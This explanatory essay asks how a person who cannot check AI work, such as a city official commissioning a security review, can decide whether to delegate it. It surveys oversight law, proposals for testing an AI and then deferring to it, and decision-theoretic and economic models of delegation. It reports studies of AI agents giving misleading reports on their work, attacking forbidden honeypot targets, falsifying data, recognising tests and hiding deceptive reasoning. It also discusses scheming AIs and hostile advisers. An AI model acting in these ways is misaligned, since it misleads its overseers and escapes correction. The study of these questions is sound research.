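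These rates probably don't carry over to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. Even so, the agents had nothing to hide and had not been told to deceive. They could have avoided a misleading report by adding one sentence about what they had skipped.

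### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union has written a version of this view into law. Article 14 of its AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. It probably wouldn't cover a security review of billing code, but it probably would cover an AI system that the same city used to assess claims for housing support.

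Makers must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to "correctly interpret" its output, "disregard, override or reverse" it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

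A manager who only chose the model would meet a small part of Article 14's requirements. The article counts deciding not to use the system as a form of oversight, and knowing a model's limits helps with both choosing and supervising it. But nobody can interpret or override an output when a router chooses the model, because the output doesn't exist yet. A manager who picks a well-tested model and never looks at a refused claim has no occasion to reverse the refusal. One who looks but can't tell whether the refusal is sound has the authority to reverse it but lacks the competence to judge whether to do so.

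The law requires people to check individual outputs only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. At least two competent people must then separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, though police, migration, border and asylum work may be exempt. For other systems, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to intervene but leaves open how often they should.

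None of these duties applies yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as deciding on benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

### When nobody can check

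Much of this may sound to the official like advice for someone who can judge the work. Anyone who argues that verification is necessary has to explain what people who can't judge it should do.

To confirm that a security report has missed nothing, a reviewer may have to go through the whole system again. In Mollick's formula, *E* is then about as large as *H*, so *pH* − (*a* + *E*) is negative whatever the value of *p*. A complete check would take more time than delegation could save, even with an excellent model.

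Tomašev and colleagues say that hard-to-verify tasks need either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. Paying an outside expert is the most promising of their options. The official would have to choose an expert whose work they can't judge, which is the same difficulty they started with. Still, a human security consultant has references, can be held legally liable, and need not be connected to the model's maker.

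Their other remedies suit the official less well. One rewards agents for siding with the majority, but the majority may share a mistake. Another holds the agent's deposit and treats the work as successful unless the delegator objects within a set period. An official who can't see a flaw won't object, so the agent gets its deposit back. If a thief finds the flaw a year later, the agent's reputation will suffer, which may protect other cities but comes too late for this one.

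More human sign-offs wouldn't necessarily help either. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who get too many approval requests start granting them without looking, and suggest saving the demanding requests for uncertain or critical steps. They also worry that people who delegate all their routine work will lose the skill to judge it, and propose giving some tasks back to humans for practice. That might preserve the judgement of any programmers the city employs, but it can't give that skill to the official, who never had it.

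The official can still get partial checks, such as the file log. OverclaimBench suggests another check, in which a programmer could plant a few known flaws in a copy of the billing code and the official could see whether the report mentions them. That might take a few hours, less time than a full second review. A report that missed the planted flaws would deserve little confidence, though a report that found them could still have missed a real flaw.

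A strict rule against delegating anything one can't verify would also stop the official from hiring a human consultant, and leaving the billing system unreviewed is no safer than having it reviewed badly. A workable rule would have to specify how much unverified work is acceptable and at what stakes. Tomašev and colleagues identify the right considerations, such as how serious a failure would be and whether it could be undone, but they set no thresholds. Where work can't be checked, their framework relies on agents with good records, which is close to the view that people can trust a tested AI without checking its work.

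## The case for testing an AI first and then trusting its work

People who can't check an AI system's work may still be able to learn a lot about the system before giving it the job. A third group of writers would put most of the effort into this earlier step. Experts would first test whether the AI has the ability the work needs and reliably uses it as intended. If the AI passes, people would defer to it, acting on its work without an independent check.

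The two most detailed proposals concern a much bigger job than a security review. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, describes an AI company whose systems work too fast, and on problems too hard, for people to follow. The company would give these systems virtually all the research on making later AI systems safe, along with the strategic decisions. Greenblatt thinks this would be hugely risky and would much prefer more time, but suspects that a company in a rush may have no better option.

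The other proposal comes from Joshua Clymer. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) examined how a developer could make a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Clymer later asked when a developer could safely "pass the buck" to AI. A researcher whose AI agents finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day might still press the button that approves each release, but wouldn't notice if the agents were faking their safety results. The official with the security report is in the same position on a smaller scale.

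### What must be true of the AI

Clymer requires the AI to be more capable than the people it replaces, in every respect that matters for the task, and also more trustworthy. Clymer uses "trustworthy" to mean that the AI's behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour in use, at least in everything that affects safety.

The standard for an AI is human oversight, which also fails because people leak secrets and make mistakes. How hard that standard is to meet depends on who would otherwise do the work. Almost any competent model reviews code better than an official who can't read it, but a human consultant is harder to match and is probably the right comparison.

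Greenblatt also requires that the AI not be scheming, which means behaving well only to gain the chance to pursue hidden aims later. It must accept correction and shutdown. On messy questions where experience rarely shows who was right, its judgement must be roughly as good as that of the best human experts in safety research. An AI that writes excellent code but misjudges which dangers matter would not meet this standard.

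Neither proposal requires perfection, because the first AIs could help to improve their successors. Clymer compares the AIs' good behaviour to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but falls out after a hard one. Clymer does not know whether the comparison holds. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like it does, but unsure how hard it would be to get AIs into that self-correcting state.

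### How the tests would work

Clymer models the tests of ability on hiring. Experts would question the AI, as in an interview, and staff would try it on real work for a while. A new AI has no work history, so developers would have to create one. They could remove a year or two of AI research from its training data, ask it to make progress from that point, and see whether it reaches the same results people did.

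Greenblatt suggests a similar test in string theory, which people have studied long enough to grade the answers. Tests could also use unpublished research, because an AI can't have memorised results that never reached its training data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk both have some.

Tests of alignment, meaning whether an AI does what its operators intend, often use a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave models very hard hacking problems and placed a second copy of the prize in nearby infrastructure that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra's result is limited evidence about other tasks.

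Testing an AI for a long project requires a long trial. Greenblatt thinks a company could spare the time for a trial a fifth as long as the real job, so testers would only have to extrapolate to a job five times longer. Grading the result is harder, because an AI working at 50 times human speed would do years' worth of work in such a trial, and people might need many months or even years to judge it.

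During testing, human experts evaluate the outputs, perhaps with help from other AI systems. After a full handover, people no longer do this routinely. The AIs monitor one another instead, and Greenblatt would have them stop and bring people back if things go badly. Clymer worries that copies of one model might all fall for the same bad idea, which a human overseer might have noticed spreading. Clymer would therefore want AIs whose failures are no more similar to one another than human failures are to AI failures.

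### Why stop just above the needed ability

A router that maximises predicted performance will pick the most capable model in the pool unless it also accounts for cost. Greenblatt would instead hand work over to an AI only slightly more capable than the job requires. People can oversee a weaker system more easily during training and testing, and Greenblatt expects it to be less likely to scheme. It would also do less damage if somebody stole it.

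Greenblatt argues that a stronger AI would save little time, because human preparation takes most of it. Suppose people need four months to test an AI, which then does work that would have taken them 20 months. At 20 times human speed the AI needs one month, and at 500 times it needs about a day, so the total falls from five months to about four. But if the work would have taken people 20 years, the slower AI needs a year and the faster one about two weeks, so the argument depends on the size of the job. Greenblatt adds that the first AIs could themselves decide whether to hand over to faster ones.

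### Deferring task by task

Greenblatt also describes deferring fully on some tasks while keeping checks or other safeguards on the rest, and expects this to matter well before anyone hands over a whole research programme. According to a footnote, people who defer would accept the final output unchecked but would probably still enforce security rules on what the AI does along the way, such as limits on its access.

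In the version closest to routing, the router would decide which model gets a task and whether anybody checks the result. It might send date extraction from invoices to a cheap model without review, because testers have graded thousands of such extractions. It might send requests for legal advice to a stronger model and have a lawyer read the output.

Somebody still has to decide whether the tests apply to the task. If the billing system is a forty-year-old program that nobody outside the city has seen, the official may not know enough to decide.

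### The assumptions set aside

Greenblatt mostly assumes that somebody else has ruled out scheming, and that the AI doesn't behave differently because it knows it is in a test. The proposal also doesn't address people who tamper with the training data or hijack the AI afterwards. These are large exclusions. Greenblatt thinks most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare probably comes from scheming.

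*Giving AIs safe motivations* says that nobody can safely and directly test whether an AI's motivations are right, because the direct test would be to give the AI a real chance to do serious harm.

Evidence suggests developers can't take the assumption about tests for granted. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies did best in its family. Developers have since replaced those models with more capable ones.

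A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, looked at models' unprompted reasoning. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports Apollo's finding that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The GPT-5 and Astra measures may differ, but GPT-5.5 voiced awareness in only 27.7% of samples at the same high setting. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one Apollo test, but Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

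It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that the setting was simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how far this influenced the attacks. Recognising a test could therefore make a model look either worse or better than it is.

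One result supports the case for testing first. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools, and found 53% fewer serious flags for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when the company excluded every case where either model had voiced awareness of a test, so voiced awareness evidently doesn't explain the improvement. Astra could still have been aware of the tests without saying so, and that might explain it. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal misbehaviour there. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, likewise reports that its Mythos 5 model's awareness of tests is significant and "not always verbalized".

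This weakens the official's test with planted flaws, because a model may recognise them as planted. An old version of the billing code would make a better test if programmers have since found real weaknesses in it and the city never published them.

### From checkable work to uncheckable work

Even with realistic tests, testers have to infer from good work on tasks they can grade that the AI will also do good work on tasks nobody can grade. Suppose an AI is one of two kinds. A steady AI does equally good work whether or not anyone could detect a mistake. A check-dependent AI was trained with rewards for whatever passed inspection, and learned to do good work only where bad work would be detected. Suppose also that the tester starts out 80% confident, an invented figure, that the AI is steady.

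Both kinds of AI succeed on 90% of ordinary graded tasks. After a thousand successes, the tester's confidence is still 80%, because both kinds were equally likely to produce them.

Now the tester withholds the answers. The tasks look like ones that nobody can grade, but the tester has the solutions. The steady AI still succeeds 90% of the time and the check-dependent one only 30%. After *n* successes in a row on independent tasks, the odds that the AI is steady are

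4 × (0.9 / 0.3)ⁿ

to 1. Three successes give odds of 108 to 1, or about 99%. But suppose the check-dependent AI recognises half of these tasks as tests and does well on those. Its success rate rises to 60%, and the same three successes give only 13.5 to 1, or 93%. If it recognises all of them, the tester is back at 80%.

There are decent reasons to expect most AIs to behave much the same after testing as during it. Finding an unknown hole in billing code takes much the same skill as finding a known one. Clymer argues that it would be odd for an AI's behaviour to change sharply at handover unless it had been faking or somebody had tampered with it. Anthropic mentions a possible partial explanation for this steadiness, which is that leading models behave well on unfamiliar requests because they have adopted the character of a helpful assistant. Small differences in that character might still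 matter in new situations.

An honest AI can still fail. A commenter on Clymer's proposal imagines a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of the economy. The musician's kindness is real, but the decisions are terrible because the new job needs skills that the old one never tested. Training can also cause failures. If human graders consistently overlook one type of weakness, an AI trained on their marks may learn to overlook it too, and graders with the same blind spot will pass the AI.

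Greenblatt proposes an experiment that could expose this second problem. Developers would train several versions of an AI under graders of different quality, then test them with a much better and more expensive check. In the security case, one version might learn from graders who spend ten minutes on each report, another from graders who spend a day. The final test would use code whose weaknesses specialists had spent months finding. If both versions do equally well, the quality of the grading seems to matter little, and good work may carry over to cases that no grader can judge. If the ten-minute version does much worse, the one-day version probably has faults that a better check would reveal.

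The curve from such an experiment can't extend past what the best available check can verify, and the real work lies beyond that. Greenblatt doesn't expect clean measurements, and thinks behavioural tests will give developers enough signal to improve their methods but not high assurance. If developers had only a few months, the testing would probably be "a huge mess". Researchers would also need a way to detect errors that nobody recognises as errors.

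### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, questioned the whole approach in a comment on Clymer's proposal. He asked how people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones can justifiably trust an AI to give them good ones. In his example, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, tries in 2020 to train an AI that would say if the funder's forecasts were groundless. The judges keep rewarding essays that reassure them, so the AI learns to reassure them. If judges can recognise good solutions, training can teach an AI to produce them, but where the judges' recognition is faulty, the AI learns to exploit the faults.

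Clymer replied by proposing a chain of small steps. Developers would build an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky working for three months. Many copies of it would build and check a simulation of six months' work, then the process would repeat for twelve months, and so on. Each step is only a small extension, so Clymer thinks the main risk is that the next AI fakes its good behaviour. People would have to detect this faking, a problem Clymer considers tractable.

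Going from three months to 32 years takes seven doublings. If each one had a 95% chance of preserving what matters, all seven would succeed about 70% of the time. Clymer argues that errors need not add up like this, because each generation would look for faults in the next and repair them. This requires the first generation to be sound.

Yudkowsky doubted this, arguing that an AI able to simulate him successfully would already be dangerous. Clymer accepted that such an AI might be dangerous by default, and said that preventing this was most of the problem. Another commenter pointed out that training against detected deceptive reasoning may mainly teach the AI to hide it better. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and checking with another, but agreed that this would need great care.

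When pressed further, Clymer said the chain of simulations was only an illustration. Clymer expects developers to train AIs mostly on tasks with known answers, then refine them on harder ones, and to examine whether an AI changes its mind in response to new evidence as the most reasonable people would. This reply is better because people can sometimes recognise sound reasoning without knowing where it will lead, and a withheld result in string theory doesn't depend on the judges' preferences.

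Testing an AI first still requires judges who know what sound reasoning looks like in the field. Experts in AI safety disagree about this, though Greenblatt thinks the judgement of several prominent experts who disagree with one another would be good enough. The official would again rely on judges they can't assess.

### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement over whether to choose, verify or test depends on questions that theory or experiment can address. One is what a person would have to believe for handing over a task to be reasonable. Others are whether a router can tell from the request alone which model will do well, whether people know when to delegate and to which system, and whether anyone can measure an AI's reliability when nobody knows the right answers. Supporters of verification also need to know whether agreement among several models can replace a check that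 no person can make. If the official can't make the choice well, it also matters whether an AI could make it instead.

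## What must a person believe for delegation to be rational?

An official who can't read code can still ask whether to hand over the security review to an AI, because the answer depends partly on what the official believes about the AI. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, gives an exact way to state those beliefs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) considers a person, the principal, who can either make a decision or let an agent make it. The principal must decide whether to delegate before learning what the agent thinks, and nobody checks the agent's choice before it takes effect.

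In their theory, the answer depends on the agent's accuracy, values and reach. Accuracy is how close the agent's beliefs are to the truth. Values are what the agent is trying to bring about, which may differ from what the principal wants. Reach is the range of problems and options the agent can take on. For example, the security model may be far more accurate than the official about payment code, tend to recommend its maker's products, and be able to try attacks that the official could not.

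Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties always pick the option with the highest expected value (the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by probability). People and neural networks often choose less consistently. But they argue that if it is hard to justify delegating everything to an agent this consistent, it will be harder to justify with an opaque one.

### Total trust

Suppose first that the agent wants exactly what the principal wants and faces the same problems, so that only their beliefs differ. The most generous form of delegation would be to let the agent make any decision at all, as if by power of attorney. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, worked out what a principal must believe to do this rationally, and called it total trust. A principal totally trusts an agent if, on learning that the agent's estimate of a quantity is at least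 *t*, the principal would also estimate it at *t* or more. In symbols,

*E*ₚ[*X* | *E*ₐ[*X*] ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*

where *E*ₐ is the agent's estimate, *E*ₚ is the principal's, and the upright bar means "given that". Dorst and colleagues proved that a principal should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if this condition holds.

The easier half of the proof shows that any failure of total trust yields a decision the principal should not delegate. Suppose the official would value a repair contract at only 8,000 euros on learning that the agent values it at 10,000 or more, and the agent must choose between the contract and a sum of cash just under 10,000. The agent will take the contract exactly when the official would think it is worth 8,000, so the official would rather take the cash every time. The harder half shows that if total trust never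 fails, no such decision exists.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two possible states, which could be that the city's payment code has a serious hole and that it doesn't. The official thinks the two are equally likely, and can either close the payment page for repairs or leave it open. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth -1.

| | There is a hole | There is no hole |
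|---|---|---|
| Agent's probability of a hole | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Agent's expected value for closing | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| Agent's expected value for leaving open | −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6 | −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 |
| Agent's choice | Close | Leave open |
| Payoff to the official | 1 | 1 |

If the official decides alone, either option is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Delegation is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The official also totally trusts this agent, whose probabilities are closer to the truth than the official's in both states. The official should therefore let the agent make any decision that depends only on whether there is a hole.

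In the example, the official starts with a strong belief that the agent leans towards the truth whichever state is real. Dorst and colleagues also describe an agent that puts a probability of 0.8 on whichever possibility is false, and delegating the same choice to that agent is worth −1. Either agent might send the official a report that is 80% confident. To tell which agent wrote it, the official would need to know how well the agent's confidence has matched the truth before, and somebody else would have to have checked that.

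Trusting an agent's answers to yes-or-no questions is not quite enough to make delegation rational either. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which a principal trusts an agent's probability for every such question but should still refuse to delegate a certain bet. The bet pays 29, −3 or −13 in three states to which the principal gives probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. The agent would accept the bet in every state, so the principal expects to lose 0.26 by delegating. A model with an excellent score on right-or-wrong questions could likewise be a poor choice for decisions that require weighing several outcomes of different sizes.

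### When the agent wants something else

An agent with different values can know everything and still choose badly for the principal. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal who would delegate every decision to such an agent must nearly agree with it about what to do, once the principal knows its dispositions. Write *D* for the fact that the agent has a particular set of beliefs and values, *u* for how much the principal values an outcome, and *v* for how much the agent does. Then for any two actions *f* and *g*,

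if *E*ₚ[*u*(*f*) | *D*] > *E*ₚ[*u*(*g*) | *D*], then *E*ₐ[*v*(*f*)] > *E*ₐ[*v*(*g*)]

If learning everything about the agent would make the principal prefer action *f* to action *g*, the agent must prefer *f* too. The two can assign different numerical values to the actions, as long as they don't rank them in opposite orders.

The proof uses a single disagreement to construct a decision that could be harmful to delegate. Suppose that the security model favours its maker's payment software, and that an official who knew this would prefer a rival's. The proof then constructs two plans that differ only if the model has this bias, in which case the city buys the maker's software under one plan and the rival's under the other. The bias can do harm in this decision but can't help the official, who has agreed to delegate every decision, including this one.

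The result assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that it might choose either way when it is indifferent. The most important assumption is that the set of possible actions includes combinations such as "do this if the agent is biased, and otherwise do that". Real delegation rarely covers so many decisions. The theorem is a good argument against handing everything to one AI, but it doesn't rule out asking an AI for a security review.

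### Trust on one kind of question

Most people already limit their trust by subject. *local trust*, an essay on the website LessWrong, points out that the National Weather Service is worth listening to about tomorrow's rain but not about share prices in ten years. This limited trust requires the rule about estimates to hold in both directions. If the agent's estimate is at least *t*, the principal's must be too, and if the agent's estimate is at most *t*, the principal's must also be at most *t*.

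Herrmann and colleagues use a bet on rain to show how much disagreement this allows. Somebody will offer the principal a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price the principal does not yet know. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will assign rain a probability of either 60% or 40%. The principal believes the agent is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if the agent's probability is 60% and certainly stay dry if it is 40%. The agent buys the ticket only if its own probability of rain is above the price.

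| Price | Agent says 60% | Agent says 40% | Value of delegating | Value of choosing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Buys | Buys | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Buys | Declines | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Declines | Declines | 0 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse, whatever the ticket's price. But at a price of 0.9, a principal who had heard the agent put the chance of rain at 60% would buy the ticket, while the agent would decline it. The principal can still be right to delegate despite this disagreement, because the only decisions at issue are bets on rain.

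Hearing the forecast before deciding whether to buy would be better still. At a price of 0.9, a principal who bought only after hearing 60% would gain 0.1 half the time, or 0.05 on average. *local trust* makes the same point about a forecaster whose 75% really means 70%. Betting on the forecaster's numbers is better than betting on one's own guess, and correcting those numbers first is better still. The official could correct the security model's stated confidence without reading any code, if someone supplied a record of how often reports at each level of confidence had proved right.

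The disagreement in the ticket example is about beliefs, as Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) state in the conference version of the paper, published under the same title. That example involves no conflict of values, but another of theirs does include different aims. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get nothing. On her own she always opens it, which is worth 2 on average. Bob, the agent, first learns one of the two values the box does not contain.

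If Bob wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would leave the box shut when he knew it held either −5 or 3, and delegating to him would be worth about 2.33 to Alice. But opening the box gives Bob either 4 more than it gives Alice or 3 less, with equal probability. If he gets 4 more, he always opens it, so his knowledge makes no difference. If he gets 3 less, he opens it only when he knows it does not hold −5, and misses many gains. Delegating is then worth about 1.92 to Alice, and she should decide for herself.

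If Bob's payoffs had differed from Alice's by only half a point in either direction, he would have made the same choices as an agent with Alice's values. A difference in values does harm only when it changes a decision. A security model's bias toward its maker's products may therefore matter little when the model only lists the files that contain card numbers, but it may matter a great deal when the model recommends what the city should buy.

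An agent's greater reach can make up for its other faults. In another example, Alice can open any of three boxes, while Bob can open those three and two better ones. Each faces one of their own boxes at random. They have the same beliefs and values, but Alice averages 0.67 and Bob 1.9, so Bob could charge her a fee of 1 and she would still gain by delegating. If all of Bob's options were better than all of Alice's, she should delegate even if he were trying to harm her. But greater reach can also make delegation worse if it gives the agent more harmful options.

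With these comparisons, the principal no longer has to trust the agent with everything. The principal compares the problems the agent would probably face with those the principal would face, and delegates if the expected result is better. This condition is far easier to meet, but the principal needs a figure for how well the agent does on problems of the relevant kind.

### How often the agent may be wrong

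A small calculation shows how good that figure has to be. Suppose that acting on a correct security report is worth 1 to the city, acting on a wrong one costs 10, and declining to use a report is worth nothing. If the agent errs with probability *m*, delegation is worth

(1 − *m*) × 1 − *m* × 10 = 1 − 11*m*

which is positive only if *m* is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. A security model that gets nine reviews in ten right errs 10% of the time. Using it without a check would be worth −0.1, slightly worse than not using it. If a wrong report cost 100, the model could afford to be wrong less than 1% of the time.

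Checking the reports raises the model's value considerably. If the city uses only reports that pass the competent reviewer from the earlier example (who passes 95% of good ones and 20% of bad ones), the same model is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.655 per review, before the reviewer's fee. This supports the writers who want verification, provided a competent reviewer exists and charges less than the check is worth.

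Someone who cannot evaluate outputs does not observe *m*. After a hundred reviews, the official has a hundred reports but does not know how many of them are bad.

Uncertainty about *m* itself lowers the value the official can expect. Suppose the official thinks *m* is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. The average is 12.5%, so delegation has an expected value of −0.375 and the official should decline. If testers could find out which figure is right, the official would delegate only at 5%, where delegation is worth 0.45. That raises the expected value per review from 0 to 0.225. Testing can therefore be worthwhile even though it improves neither the model nor any particular report. How to estimate *m* without known answers is a separate problem.

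A natural remedy would be to learn from experience. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating repeated delegation as a "bandit" problem, in which the principal tries each option and gradually favours the one that has worked best. In their preliminary simulations, the principal usually settled on the right choice. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a more elaborate policy that gives an AI more or less authority as evidence about it changes. In simulated cases, simple rules did well when conditions were stable, while Dixon's policy was the best all-round choice when the AI's quality varied.

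Both methods need informative feedback. A gambler sees the result of each pull of a slot machine, but nobody tells the official when a security report has missed something. Herrmann and colleagues add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because one bad trial may do too much harm.

### Limiting an agent whose aims are unknown

Economists have long studied when to delegate to informed but self-interested agents. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the effective control over it, which may lie with whoever has the information. An official who approves whatever the security model recommends has formal authority, but the model largely determines what happens. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared delegating with asking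 for advice. A biased expert may distort advice, so a principal can do better by letting the expert decide if the bias is small relative to the principal's uncertainty.

Suppose the official must set a repair budget, and the harm from a wrong figure grows with the square of the error. The official's own guess is typically off by 30,000 euros. A model can compute the right figure but always adds 20,000. With errors measured in thousands of euros, the harm is 20² = 400 from delegating and 30² = 900 from guessing, so the official should delegate. Now suppose the model adds either nothing or 50,000, with equal probability. Its average bias is only 25,000, but the expected harm is (0² + 50²) / 2 = 1,250, so the official should keep the decision.

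Herrmann and colleagues object that the classic models assume a known bias, which is unrealistic for AI. Even when the bias is known, whether to delegate also depends on how the agent uses its information. In *Confidence and Organizations* (2026), an economic model of delegation, an extremely underconfident agent with an average bias is never worth delegating to, while an extremely overconfident one can be. The underconfident agent makes too little use of what it knows.

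In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask what a principal should do about an AI that may be either wholly on their side or wholly against them. In their example, a hospital knows that a risky treatment helps 40% of patients, but not which ones. It earns 1 for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each it treats wrongly. The hospital gives the AI an extra fact about patients that divides them into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks the AI how the groups differ.

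Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. In the best case the AI reports this, and the average payoff is 0.4 per patient. In the worst case it reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. The hospital can't detect the lie, because two thirds of 60% is 40%, which agrees with its data. It treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and the average payoff is −0.6. Checking an AI's claims against known averages therefore isn't enough to catch a hostile AI.

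The hospital can instead limit how many patients the AI can affect. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the extra fact separates 1% from the other 99%, a hostile AI can cause wrong treatment for at most 1%. It can't justify treating the other 99%, because the hospital knows only 25% need treatment. But the hospital also loses most of the benefit a helpful AI could have provided.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), a June 2026 revision with a changed model, separates two kinds of limit. The hospital fixes how many patients in each group receive treatment, and the AI chooses which ones. The hospital also restricts how informative the AI's data can be. In one example, the treatment helps 4/9 of patients, and the hospital gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8.

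| Rule | Best case | Worst case | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat 4/9, with no limit on data | 4/9 | −4/9 | −1/9 |
| Treat 1/6, with limited data | 1/6 | −1/18 | 1/36 |

The data limit in the last row ensures that at least a third of any patients the AI singles out would benefit. A hostile AI can then do much less harm, while a helpful one can still find patients who are certain to benefit. Without a data limit, fixing how many patients are treated doesn't improve the trade-off, because each gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case.

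Fudenberg and Liang also find that a hospital should rely on the AI first for groups where treating and not treating are about equally good, because there the hospital loses least by departing from its own default. If a wrong treatment did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, the two options would be equally good at a 10/11 chance of success instead of 50%, the same threshold as in the calculation about security reports.

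Under these rules, an auditor can count treatments instead of evaluating the AI's individual decisions. But someone must already have measured how often the treatment works in each group, which requires judging past outcomes. The hospital must also know the limits of data whose meaning it doesn't understand. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that these limits are abstract quantities in their model and leave open how to derive them from real data.

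The approach only partly suits the official. The city could let the security model close exactly two of its forty payment pages, and the official could confirm the number without reading code. That would limit the harm from needless closures. But Fudenberg and Liang give inaction a payoff of zero, whereas the official most fears a security hole that the model leaves out of its report. Limiting what the model may do can't prevent such an omission.

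Another approach limits how far a claim can sway the listener. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an adviser who tells the truth with a known probability and otherwise may say anything. Under the decision rule that does best in the worst case, the listener takes advice at face value if it would leave their belief inside a "trust region", and otherwise goes only as far as the region's boundary. With a boundary at 90%, an official who reads that the billing system is 99.9% safe would act as if it were 90% safe. The official can apply this rule without understanding the report, but needs to know the probability that the adviser is truthful. If that probability is below a certain level, the advice may add nothing.

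### What a router would have to know

The theory favours routing tasks among models over giving them all to one. If a router sends only card-number searches to the security model, it doesn't matter whether that model would also choose suppliers well, and biases that never affect those searches can do no harm. This is the soundest part of the case for specialised models, and it doesn't require them to share all of a person's values. But a model's permissions must be as narrow as its task, because the theorems apply to every decision the model can make, including those outside its assigned task.

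The router must also identify the kind of problem correctly and have the model's record on that kind of problem. Suppose that the security model errs on 5% of modern web systems and 30% of very old programs, and that a fifth of the systems the router labels "modern" are in fact very old programs. The error rate on jobs with that label is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. By the earlier calculation, each correctly labelled job is worth 0.45 to the city, but the average job with the label is worth −0.1, so the router's mistakes make an otherwise adequate model not worth using.

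An official could make the same mistake, and may also misjudge how good each model is. Neither the official nor the router can discover from unchecked reports that the label was wrong. They would need graded examples of both old and modern programs, and some feature of the request that shows which kind it involves before any model starts work.

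## Can the right model be picked from the task alone?

For many kinds of work, researchers have graded examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands. They have used these to train routers and to measure how often a router, choosing before any model has started, picks one that will succeed. Routers are fairly good at recognising the kind of request but poor at predicting which model will get that particular request right.

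### From wording to a forecast

An encoder, usually a small language model, first converts the request into a list of numbers called an embedding. Requests with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so "check this login page for weaknesses" is close to "is this password form secure?" and far from a request for a poem. Lu and colleagues tested encoders that produce between 384 and 1,024 numbers per request.

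The rest of the router converts the embedding into a probability, for each model in the pool, that the model will get the request right. In a common design, a training program compares these forecasts with the marks on past requests and computes a penalty that is larger for worse forecasts. If the router gave the security model a 70% chance of getting a request right, the penalty is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, if the model did so and −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, if it didn't. The training program adjusts the router's settings little by little to lower the total penalty. For a new request, the router then picks the model with the highest probability, or the highest probability minus the weighted cost if money matters.

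Nearest-neighbour routing does without this training. It copies what worked on the *k* marked requests whose embeddings are closest to the new one:

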